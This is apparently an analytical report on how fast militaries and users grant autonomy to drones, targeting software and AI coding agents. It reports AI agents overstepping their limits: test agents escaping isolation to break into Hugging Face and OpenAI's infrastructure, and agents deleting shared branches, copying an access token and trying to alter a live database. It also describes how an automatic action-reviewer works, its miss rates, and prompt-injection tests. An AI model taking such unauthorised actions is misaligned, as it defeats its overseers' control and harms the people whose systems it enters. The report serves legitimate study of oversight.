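which holds for any P above $75. With the least favourable figures in the reported ranges, 20% and 70%, the threshold is $120. Almost any drone that can carry a warhead costs more than that. Mansfield's finding that profitable innovations spread faster would predict a very quick take-up.

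In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, only about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The share has probably risen a lot since then. By August 2025 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, was saying that AI was in use virtually everywhere, though he added that it makes mistakes. Mykhailo Fedorov, while in office, wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*.

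Even if machine vision reached 100% adoption, people would still choose the targets. Steckler reports that all uncrewed systems in the war needed at least one pilot, and often a whole crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A new pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst estimates that at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, but learning to switch on a guidance mode is only a small part of learning to fly missions. These findings suggest that automating one function has not yet removed the need for a person.

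#### A cable instead of a computer

Jamming is the main reason to make drones more autonomous, but militaries can also counter it without reducing human control. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. No one can jam the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact.

Russia has tried both fibre-optic cables and onboard AI computers on its Molniya drones. The Institute for the Study of War noted footage from September 2025 of Molniya-2 drones with fibre-optic cables, apparently the first such strikes in the Kherson direction. By July 2026 Ukrainian forces were shooting down Molniya drones that carried AI computers instead. In the United States, a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance contest with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

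Forecasts based on need can overestimate how fast autonomy will spread. By 2023, analysts could see that jamming would make autonomy valuable, but a cheap substitute met part of the need without transferring authority to a machine. Forecasts for AI agents face the same risk, because a faster way for people to approve actions could reduce the pressure to remove human approval.

#### War does not remove every barrier

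Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through a camera feed, and later resisted fibre-optic ones, because both looked like low-grade technology. They relented when frontline units demanded the drones. Fedorov said in an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that he raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60% to 90% during his six months as defence minister. He clashed with generals and, by his account, with lobbyists for makers of older weapons. President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov and then, after protests, dismissed the general who had feuded with him.

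Moving a third of a weapons budget within six months is much faster than Replicator. The political fight it caused suggests that even a country fighting for survival has a limit to how quickly its institutions will change.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Until 2026, the public evidence from Ukraine mostly concerned machines that completed tasks a person had started. Three sets of reports from summer 2026 described greater autonomy, but the quality of their evidence varies a lot.

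| Reported event | Who reports it | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drones kill Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | The drones' developer | None; the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it |
| Ukrainian drones choose targets in strikes in occupied Crimea | Fedorov, the former defence minister | None, but he was responsible for the armed forces |
| A Russian drone kills three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts | Nvidia identified its computers in photographs of two other drones |

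The first claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked them in a setting called "Terminator mode". AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones sent back no video and that the company has not repeated the trial. Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote, so his word alone is weak evidence. Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and engages targets without a person.

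The Zaporizhzhia case is better documented. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian experts, software chose the exact target once the drone was near the station, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

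Investigators gave several reasons for thinking that no one was flying the fatal drone, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones had cameras but no antennas, the fatal one flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals, and wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. One would also expect a drone that simply flies to set coordinates to have no antennas and transmit no radio signals. The recognition code is therefore the most important evidence, but it comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

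Outside sources have confirmed only the hardware. Earlier in the summer, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* pointed out that no independent laboratory had publicly identified the chip. Nvidia has since confirmed that its computer appears in reporters' photographs of two drones, but neither is the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia sells the module in many countries but not in Russia, and says that resellers make it widely available. A computer of this kind makes onboard targeting possible, but its presence does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target on 6 July.

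Later accounts add little independent evidence. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and The Insider both rely on the same New York Times investigation. Around October 2026, Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reported that Ukrainian military officials still say people decide whether to use lethal force, while developers say autonomous weapons are getting closer.

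The general claim that Russia is testing such weapons has more support. Ukrainian officials date the Zaporizhzhia trials to May 2026, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes an AI-equipped Molniya that Ukrainian forces shot down there before 9 July. Ukrainian engineers also examined another Russian drone, the V2U, which had no parts for an operator link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U appeared to select its own targets and use visual markings to coordinate in groups.

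#### How autonomous were they?

The reports use "fully autonomous" for different amounts of freedom. At Chasiv Yar, according to the developer, the drones could attack anything they found in an area. At Zaporizhzhia, a person had already chosen the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only picked the point to hit, much as some guided missiles have long done, but if the propane tank was the target, the software selected it. The Pentagon's definition depends on whether the software selects the target, so Roff's old question about what "select" means now matters in practice.

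Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the July strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Her claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. The Harpy could already choose among enemy radars in the 1990s, and analysts still disagree about the Kargu-2 in Libya. The use of learned image recognition to pick targets in a city, on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, seems to be new.

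Attacks in which a drone selects its target unaided also seem rare. Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones a day, while the reports of unaided target selection concern trials. Fedorov said that Ukraine's version had struck targets in Crimea but was not in mass production. These events may mark first fielding for this kind of weapon, but they leave its share of uses near zero. Later growth could be hard to detect because, as Small Wars Journal notes, a drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video. The more autonomous an attack is, the less evidence may remain that a machine made the decision.

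### Maven and the speed of software

Project Maven has since grown from drone video into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets for attack. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on how many targets the process could handle:

- Before computer vision, fewer than 100 a day.
- With computer vision, 1,000 a day.
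- After the system also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, 5,000 a day.

That is at least a tenfold rise followed by a fivefold one. No drone programme in Steckler's study had a comparable rise. The software needed no factory, Chinese batteries or new airfields, and it fitted into work that the staff already did. Adoption-capacity theory would predict a quick spread, because the language model let people complete each step faster without changing the chain of command.

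The last increase was quick partly because the Pentagon had spent years building the platform, connecting its data and training users before it added a language model. GPS-guided bombs also spread rapidly after a long period of preparation, once the satellites and aircraft were ready. A forecaster who measured only the last step would overestimate how fast an organisation without such a platform could follow.

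Political opposition also slowed the programme for a time. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company limited military use of its model. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used the model as they began operations in Iran. A supplier's refusal can slow adoption, but it has little effect when the customer already depends on the product or can go elsewhere.

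#### What the figure of 5,000 measures

American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is roughly 7% of the figure of 5,000 targets processed a day. Some processed targets may have been duplicates or rejected by reviewers, and commanders may have lacked the aircraft or the reason to strike the rest. The 5,000 figure is best read as a measure of the capacity to process targets.

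The figure doesn't measure accuracy, and faster processing can reduce the time for checking. Suppose 50 officers each review targets for 12 hours a day, or 36,000 minutes in total. At 100 targets a day, they have six hours for each one. At 1,000 they have 36 minutes, and at 5,000 about seven. These staffing numbers are invented, but for any fixed team, the time per target falls in proportion as the number of targets rises. A person still approves each strike, so the degree of control on paper is the same. In practice the person has less control, because at 5,000 targets a day the time to check each one is a fiftieth of what it was at 100.

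People accepted more of the software's work with less time to examine it. This form of autonomy cannot appear in the catalogues of weapons, because no weapon gained a function and no authority gave a machine permission to fire. SIPRI's warning about the "passive approver" applies here more than to most of the weapons in its dataset.

Steckler thinks Maven sped up American airstrikes without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. He compares counts of targets with the counts of bombs and sorties in Vietnam, which were a notoriously bad measure of progress.

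### Is military AI "abnormal"?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, sees the same events very differently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect civilian AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, but treat military AI as an exception that needs its own analysis. Sullivan tries to provide one in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), arguing that three features of military life weaken the checks that slow adoption elsewhere.

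Rivalry can speed adoption, because a commander who waits for a technology to mature may face an enemy who did not. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls adoption a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as riskier than imperfect alignment. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Private industry has no central authority that can push thousands of organisations in this way.

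**Others bear the consequences.** A company that deploys a bad tool loses customers or gets sued, but taxpayers pay for a failed weapons programme, and civilians may die when a targeting tool errs. Sullivan's main example is Israel's use of the AI tools Lavender and Habsora in Gaza, which raised the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. He argues that even if every target was lawful, the total harm to civilians could rise steeply, because the law weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each strike separately, not for all strikes together. He makes a similar point about Ukraine's programme for foreign companies to test weapons at the front, where Ukrainian soldiers and civilians carry the risk of failure.

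Few outsiders can check a classified targeting system for errors, whereas judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation. The armed forces also often lack reliable information about whom they hit. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

#### Where the two accounts describe different things

Sullivan describes armed forces moving very fast, while Steckler describes an army that took 12 years to change its fitness test. Much of this conflict disappears when their examples are sorted by the kind of technology and by whether the country was fighting a major war.

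| | Major combat | Peace or limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Software that helps people decide** | Maven in Iran; Lavender and Habsora in Gaza | AI tools that the Pentagon has given to millions of staff |
| **Machines that move and strike** | Ukraine's guidance modules and two-week approvals | Replicator, Fire Scout, Apache and Shadow |

Sullivan takes most of his evidence from the top row and Steckler from the bottom right. Steckler agrees that software is simpler to build and spread, but he expects it to meet some of the same resistance. Both would probably accept that adoption is fastest in the top left cell and slowest in the bottom right. Forecasters should therefore be wary of averaging the cells into one rate for "military AI".

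Adoption speed differs across the cells, but no armed forces in any of them have openly and routinely allowed machines to attack people without human approval. The reported exceptions are trials. Rivalry, money and software have all sped up the steps before the decision to fire.

#### Where they disagree about the facts

Sullivan writes that armed forces can buy quickly through fast-track and "urgent needs" procedures. LUCAS supports this claim, but Steckler's Fire Scout example fits it poorly, since the Navy ordered the Fire Scout to meet an urgent need and still took seven years to get it into service. Neither author counts how many urgent purchases arrived on time, so it is unsettled whether these procedures are generally fast.

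Sullivan and Steckler also differ on whether rivalry is enough to speed adoption. Competition with China was already intense when the Pentagon launched Replicator, and the programme missed its target by a wide margin. Steckler concludes that the barriers will not fall quickly without an existential threat. His evidence on this point is stronger, at least for machines, but the two studies partly describe different years. Replicator began in 2023, while Sullivan relies heavily on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. In May 2025, a few months before Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74% in the staff of its testing office. It has also abolished its formal process for setting weapons requirements. With those decisions, leaders removed barriers in the way Sullivan describes. Steckler fears that the cuts will backfire, because soldiers will not use equipment they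 do not trust.

Their most useful disagreement concerns who pays for mistakes. Sullivan says that armed forces pass the costs on to others. Steckler describes officers who avoid failure because it would hurt their careers, and the warship captain who put off an AI update in the middle of a fight, when his own crew would have suffered if it had gone wrong. Both can be right, because the share of the cost that falls on the decision-maker varies from case to case. One can write this as a simple rule, in which an authority lets a machine act without approval when

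D > sE.

D is what the authority expects to lose by waiting for a person's approval, E is the total harm it expects from the machine's errors, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the authority. Suppose D is 20 and E is 100, in the same unit. If s is 0.1, the authority expects to bear 10 of the harm, which is less than it would lose by waiting, so it lets the machine act without approval. If s is 0.5, it expects to bear 50 and refuses, even though the machine is just as reliable.

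The rule leaves out law, conscience and habit, but it accounts for several cases. Ship guns had a very large D because a ship that waited for approval might sink. Explosive vehicle protection had a high s for the US Army because its own soldiers might be standing nearby. Jamming raised D for Ukrainian drone units until fibre-optic cable lowered it again. By Sullivan's account, s was low in the Gaza case.

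Sullivan contrasts armed forces with hospitals, where doctors may be liable if they rely on AI advice before it becomes standard practice. Liability raises s. If the rule is roughly right, two organisations with the same agent and the same error rate could grant it permission many years apart, depending on who is liable for its errors.

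## How fast are AI agents being given autonomy now?

If liability makes people slower to give agents autonomy, agents should gain it first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Software development fits that description, and most of the evidence comes from there. The evidence covers what agents can do, how widely people use them, and how much they may do without approval. These three are changing at different speeds.

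### What agents can do

The most widely cited measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it completes half the time. METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour the model can replace at that success rate, not to how long it can work alone, and that the model usually finishes much faster.

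In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 27 hours reported in November is close to her forecast, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

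The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

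A success rate of 50% is far too low for changing prescriptions. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A rough estimate is possible if the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Suppose also that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Then

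99% horizon = 50% horizon / 5^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ 50% horizon / 207.

A 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about eight minutes at 99%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and nobody has checked whether the straight-line relationship holds as far out as 99%. If the same doubling time applied, the 99% horizon would pass an hour in under a year.

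Agents also do worse on work that people assign them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI says its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varies a lot by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

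The writer Ramez Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate horizons at 80% success. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). He calculates that benchmark-based estimates for matched models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, which would be about six and nine hours (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

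Judgement is harder to test than coding. METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet Faisal writes that the best model was "borderline above the bar" on that task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Many high-stakes decisions resemble this kind of work more than coding, because nobody can check the answer immediately.

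### How widely people use them

Surveys usually measure the use of AI in general, so they overstate the use of agents. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 45% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 10% used it daily. The share who used it at all was 76% in technology, 58% in finance, 37% in health care and 33% in retail. These shares have very probably risen since.

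The US Census Bureau's regular business survey put AI use at about 10% of firms in autumn 2025. When the survey switched from asking about use in producing goods or services to asking about use in any business function, the figure rose to about 17%. Joining the two series would show a jump in adoption that came mostly from the change in wording, as with the catalogues of weapons.

In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of organisations were scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the organisation, and another 39% were experimenting with agents. No more than 10% were scaling agents in any single business function, such as finance or IT. These figures may be too high, because the respondents were mostly managers who chose to answer.

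The use of AI agents in software has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. People who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

None of these figures shows what agents may do unsupervised.

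### How much people let agents do

The most detailed public evidence on permission is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or sending a message) that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves, and they checked its answers against internal data where they could.

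One measure of autonomy is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median run lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest runs grew a lot. In early autumn 2025, one run in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

The increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The inference is reasonable, but run length is a loose measure of how much autonomy people allow. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, which would make autonomy appear to fall.

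An increase from 25 to 45 minutes in three months is a doubling about every three and a half months, almost the same as METR's figure for ability. If that rate continued for a year, runs would reach about eight hours by January 2027. But the 45-minute figure had already slipped back by mid-February. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have brought more routine work.

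#### Experience is not calendar time

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed about 750 used it in more than 40%. These figures are grouped by the number of sessions completed, not by date, so they don't show how fast automatic approval spread over time.

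The overall rate of automatic approval can change differently from any individual's behaviour. Suppose newcomers approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users do so in 40%.

| | Share of sessions by newcomers | Share with automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before a surge of new users | 50% | 30% |
| After the surge | 75% | 25% |

Users become more trusting with practice, but the overall share falls because so many beginners have joined. Once growth in new users slows, this increasing trust would raise the share.

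The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then, which would explain part of the rise. To measure the change over time, Anthropic would have to publish the monthly share of all sessions, or all actions, that ran without approval.

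Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Navies made the same shift with automatic guns, although a programmer usually has much more time to step in than a gun operator does.

#### What kind of actions?

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few percent at most. Anthropic notes that a programmer can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Trust may therefore grow more slowly in those fields.

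Of the sampled calls, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share was probably below 73%. But some customers may have people check the results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Reading a file counts the same as deleting a database, so an agent that reads more files before it deletes something lowers the percentage without reducing the harm. The most useful number for forecasting high-stakes autonomy would be the share of irreversible actions that nobody approved, which Anthropic did not report. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to lack human involvement, unapproved irreversible actions would make up about 0.2% of the total.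 The real figure could be anywhere between zero and 0.8%.

The June study tracks changes over time, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to build it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating live software usually matter more than mistakes in a draft, so some use is moving towards higher stakes. The study leaves out sessions that run with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says these are a substantial part of all activity, and they are probably the most autonomous part.

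### When software takes over the approving

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual users of Claude Code. In this mode, software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. The change applied to new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans from 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Business customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic planned to switch them over later.

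Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how actions are checked in this mode. Claude can read files and edit those inside the user's project without any check, because version control makes the edits easy to undo. Other actions go to a second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the second model reviews the action more carefully. It sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

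#### The case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that people were barely reviewing anything. Users approved 97% of requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they gave plans more attention.

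A controlled study gives stronger evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and during each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the software would have blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the software missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

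The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so their share of the harm, in the rule from the previous section, was close to zero. Someone protecting a hospital's database would probably check more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well people review actions in high-stakes settings. The drop over a long session probably happens in those settings too, since officers checking targets face the same problem.

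Anthropic's other tests let different shares of dangerous actions through:

| Test of the automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (earlier version) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (earlier version) | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the controlled study | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, before improvements | 12% |
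| The same kind of attacks after improvements | 7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from the 52 most realistic cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for the riskiest work. Anthropic's own model graded the harm.

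Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode makes its product more convenient. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode merge about 25% more code changes. In its favour, it hired outside testers for some of the work and published the unfavourable 17% figure. It also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

#### A rate in calendar time

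Many users had stopped reviewing the agent's actions long before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks switched off. For these users, auto mode adds a check and suspends their broadest rules. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers had grown tired of approving requests and were turning the checks off.

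The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Because this is a rate in calendar time, the logistic formula can convert it into a 10-to-90 time. The slope of the curve is rA(1 − A/K), where A is the share, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate. With A = 0.495, a slope of 0.52 a year and a ceiling of 100%, r is about 2.1 a year and the 10-to-90 time is about two years. With a ceiling of 70%, the time is a little over one year. The fit for guided bombs gave 13 to 19 years.

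The comparison favors the agents, because one company's customers only had to change a free setting on work they could mostly undo, while an air force had to buy bombs and refit aircraft. The measure also counts people who have such a rule, however rarely they use it. Claude Code asked for approval by default in February but not in August. A change in the default can move a large share of users in a week, so a curve fitted to the earlier growth would not have predicted the August change.

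### Other developers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar "Auto-review" mode, so two competing companies have now built software to take over routine approvals. Codex also has a "Full Access" mode that needs no approval. A testing firm hired by Anthropic tried to hijack both companies' agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% worked against an OpenAI model in Auto-review and 19% in Full Access. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced. Most of the difference probably came from the models, since only 0.09% of attacks worked against the Claude models with all checks off.

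Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published how often users waive approval. OpenAI's reports concern its own researchers. In September it said its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this measures running time, not output. It also doesn't measure permission, because an agent can run for hours and still need a person to accept the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system, which is close to the division of labour in Anthropic's June study.

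### Outside software

There are individual cases of AI agents being given autonomy in high-stakes settings, but almost no rates. Anthropic's February study rated groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and several of the groups involve health, money or physical danger.

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
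| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The researchers could not tell which of these actions were real, since some may have been tests, and did not know whether the trades went through. Because they picked these examples for high risk or high autonomy, the table cannot show whether people generally give agents less freedom as the risk rises.

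In health care, Utah has gone furthest in public. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a regulator allows software from a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the pilot excludes new prescriptions and drugs with a high risk of abuse. Someone is liable for the software's mistakes, and the company took out malpractice insurance for it. Garner Health, a health-care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, but it did so for developing software, so the decision is not evidence about treating patients.

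Payment companies and software firms are building ways for agents to spend money. A standard that Google published in September 2025 lets a customer sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy tickets below a certain price when they go on sale, and an agent can then pay while the customer is away. The customer approves a category of payments instead of each one. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many such purchases take place.

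Guidance on infrastructure is stricter. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries advised operators of industrial control systems not to let language models make safety decisions. The best-documented high-stakes use in government is the Pentagon's Maven, where a language model speeds up targeting while people still approve each strike.

### After the July break-in

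In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, joined the attack. On 19 July, agents in the ExploitGym tests also gained access to OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to a company report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). The report's URL indicates that the agents built on other agents' work.

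Nobody had given the agents permission for any of this, so the break-ins were failures of containment. There is little public sign that they made customers more cautious about the permissions they do grant. Anthropic announced its new default less than three weeks after the second breach and extended it to other apps in October. Anthropic's customers had less reason to worry than OpenAI's, since the agents were not Claude, but no comparable figures exist for OpenAI's customers. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review at about the time of Anthropic's announcement, though nothing shows that the incidents prompted it.

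Anthropic's response to its own, smaller incidents is better documented. Its internal log includes cases of agents deleting shared branches of code, copying an engineer's access token to another computer system and trying to alter a live database. In response, the company built the automatic reviewer instead of returning to closer human approval. The US Army similarly revised the Patriot system's software and kept its automatic mode after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

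Organizations may be withdrawing AI agents' permission to act without approval more often than it appears. A hospital or bank that told its staff to switch manual approval back on would have little reason to announce it, and the companies that could see the change in their logs have not published monthly figures.

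## Which history is the adoption of AI agents most like?

The 10-to-90 times so far are roughly 13 to 19 years for guided weapons and about two years for programmers' rules that let coding agents run commands without asking permission. Agents' authority to make payments and write prescriptions could spread at either pace, or at one closer to that of civilian machines such as automatic landing systems and driverless taxis. Choosing between these histories requires knowing which features of a technology determine how fast it spreads.

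### Seven features that separate weapons from agents

In the table, "too slow" means that agents will probably gain autonomy faster than weapon functions did, and "too fast" means the reverse.

| Feature | Weapon functions | AI agents | The military rate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions | Forces replace or refit hardware | Developers update software | Too slow |
| Range of tasks | One narrow task | Many tasks with one model | Too slow for ability, too fast for permission |
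| Testing | Often years of trials before fielding | Little outside testing before release | Too slow without a regulator, too fast with one |
| Adversary | An enemy tries to defeat the system | Thieves and hackers attack some tasks | Too slow for most tasks |
| Errors | Mostly permanent | Some are easy to undo | Too slow where people can undo them |
| Cost of errors | Often falls on outsiders | Often falls on the organisation | Too fast |
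| Permission | A few officials in each state | Thousands of firms, users and regulators | Too slow for the first uses |

If an armed force replaces a thirtieth of its vehicles each year, a new function needs 24 years to rise from 10% to 90% of them, even if commanders want it sooner. An agent's developer can offer a new ability to every customer in a day. But offering an ability does not make people use it, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI had the software choose the model automatically. Agents can therefore spread without waiting for new hardware, but habits and default settings can still slow their use.

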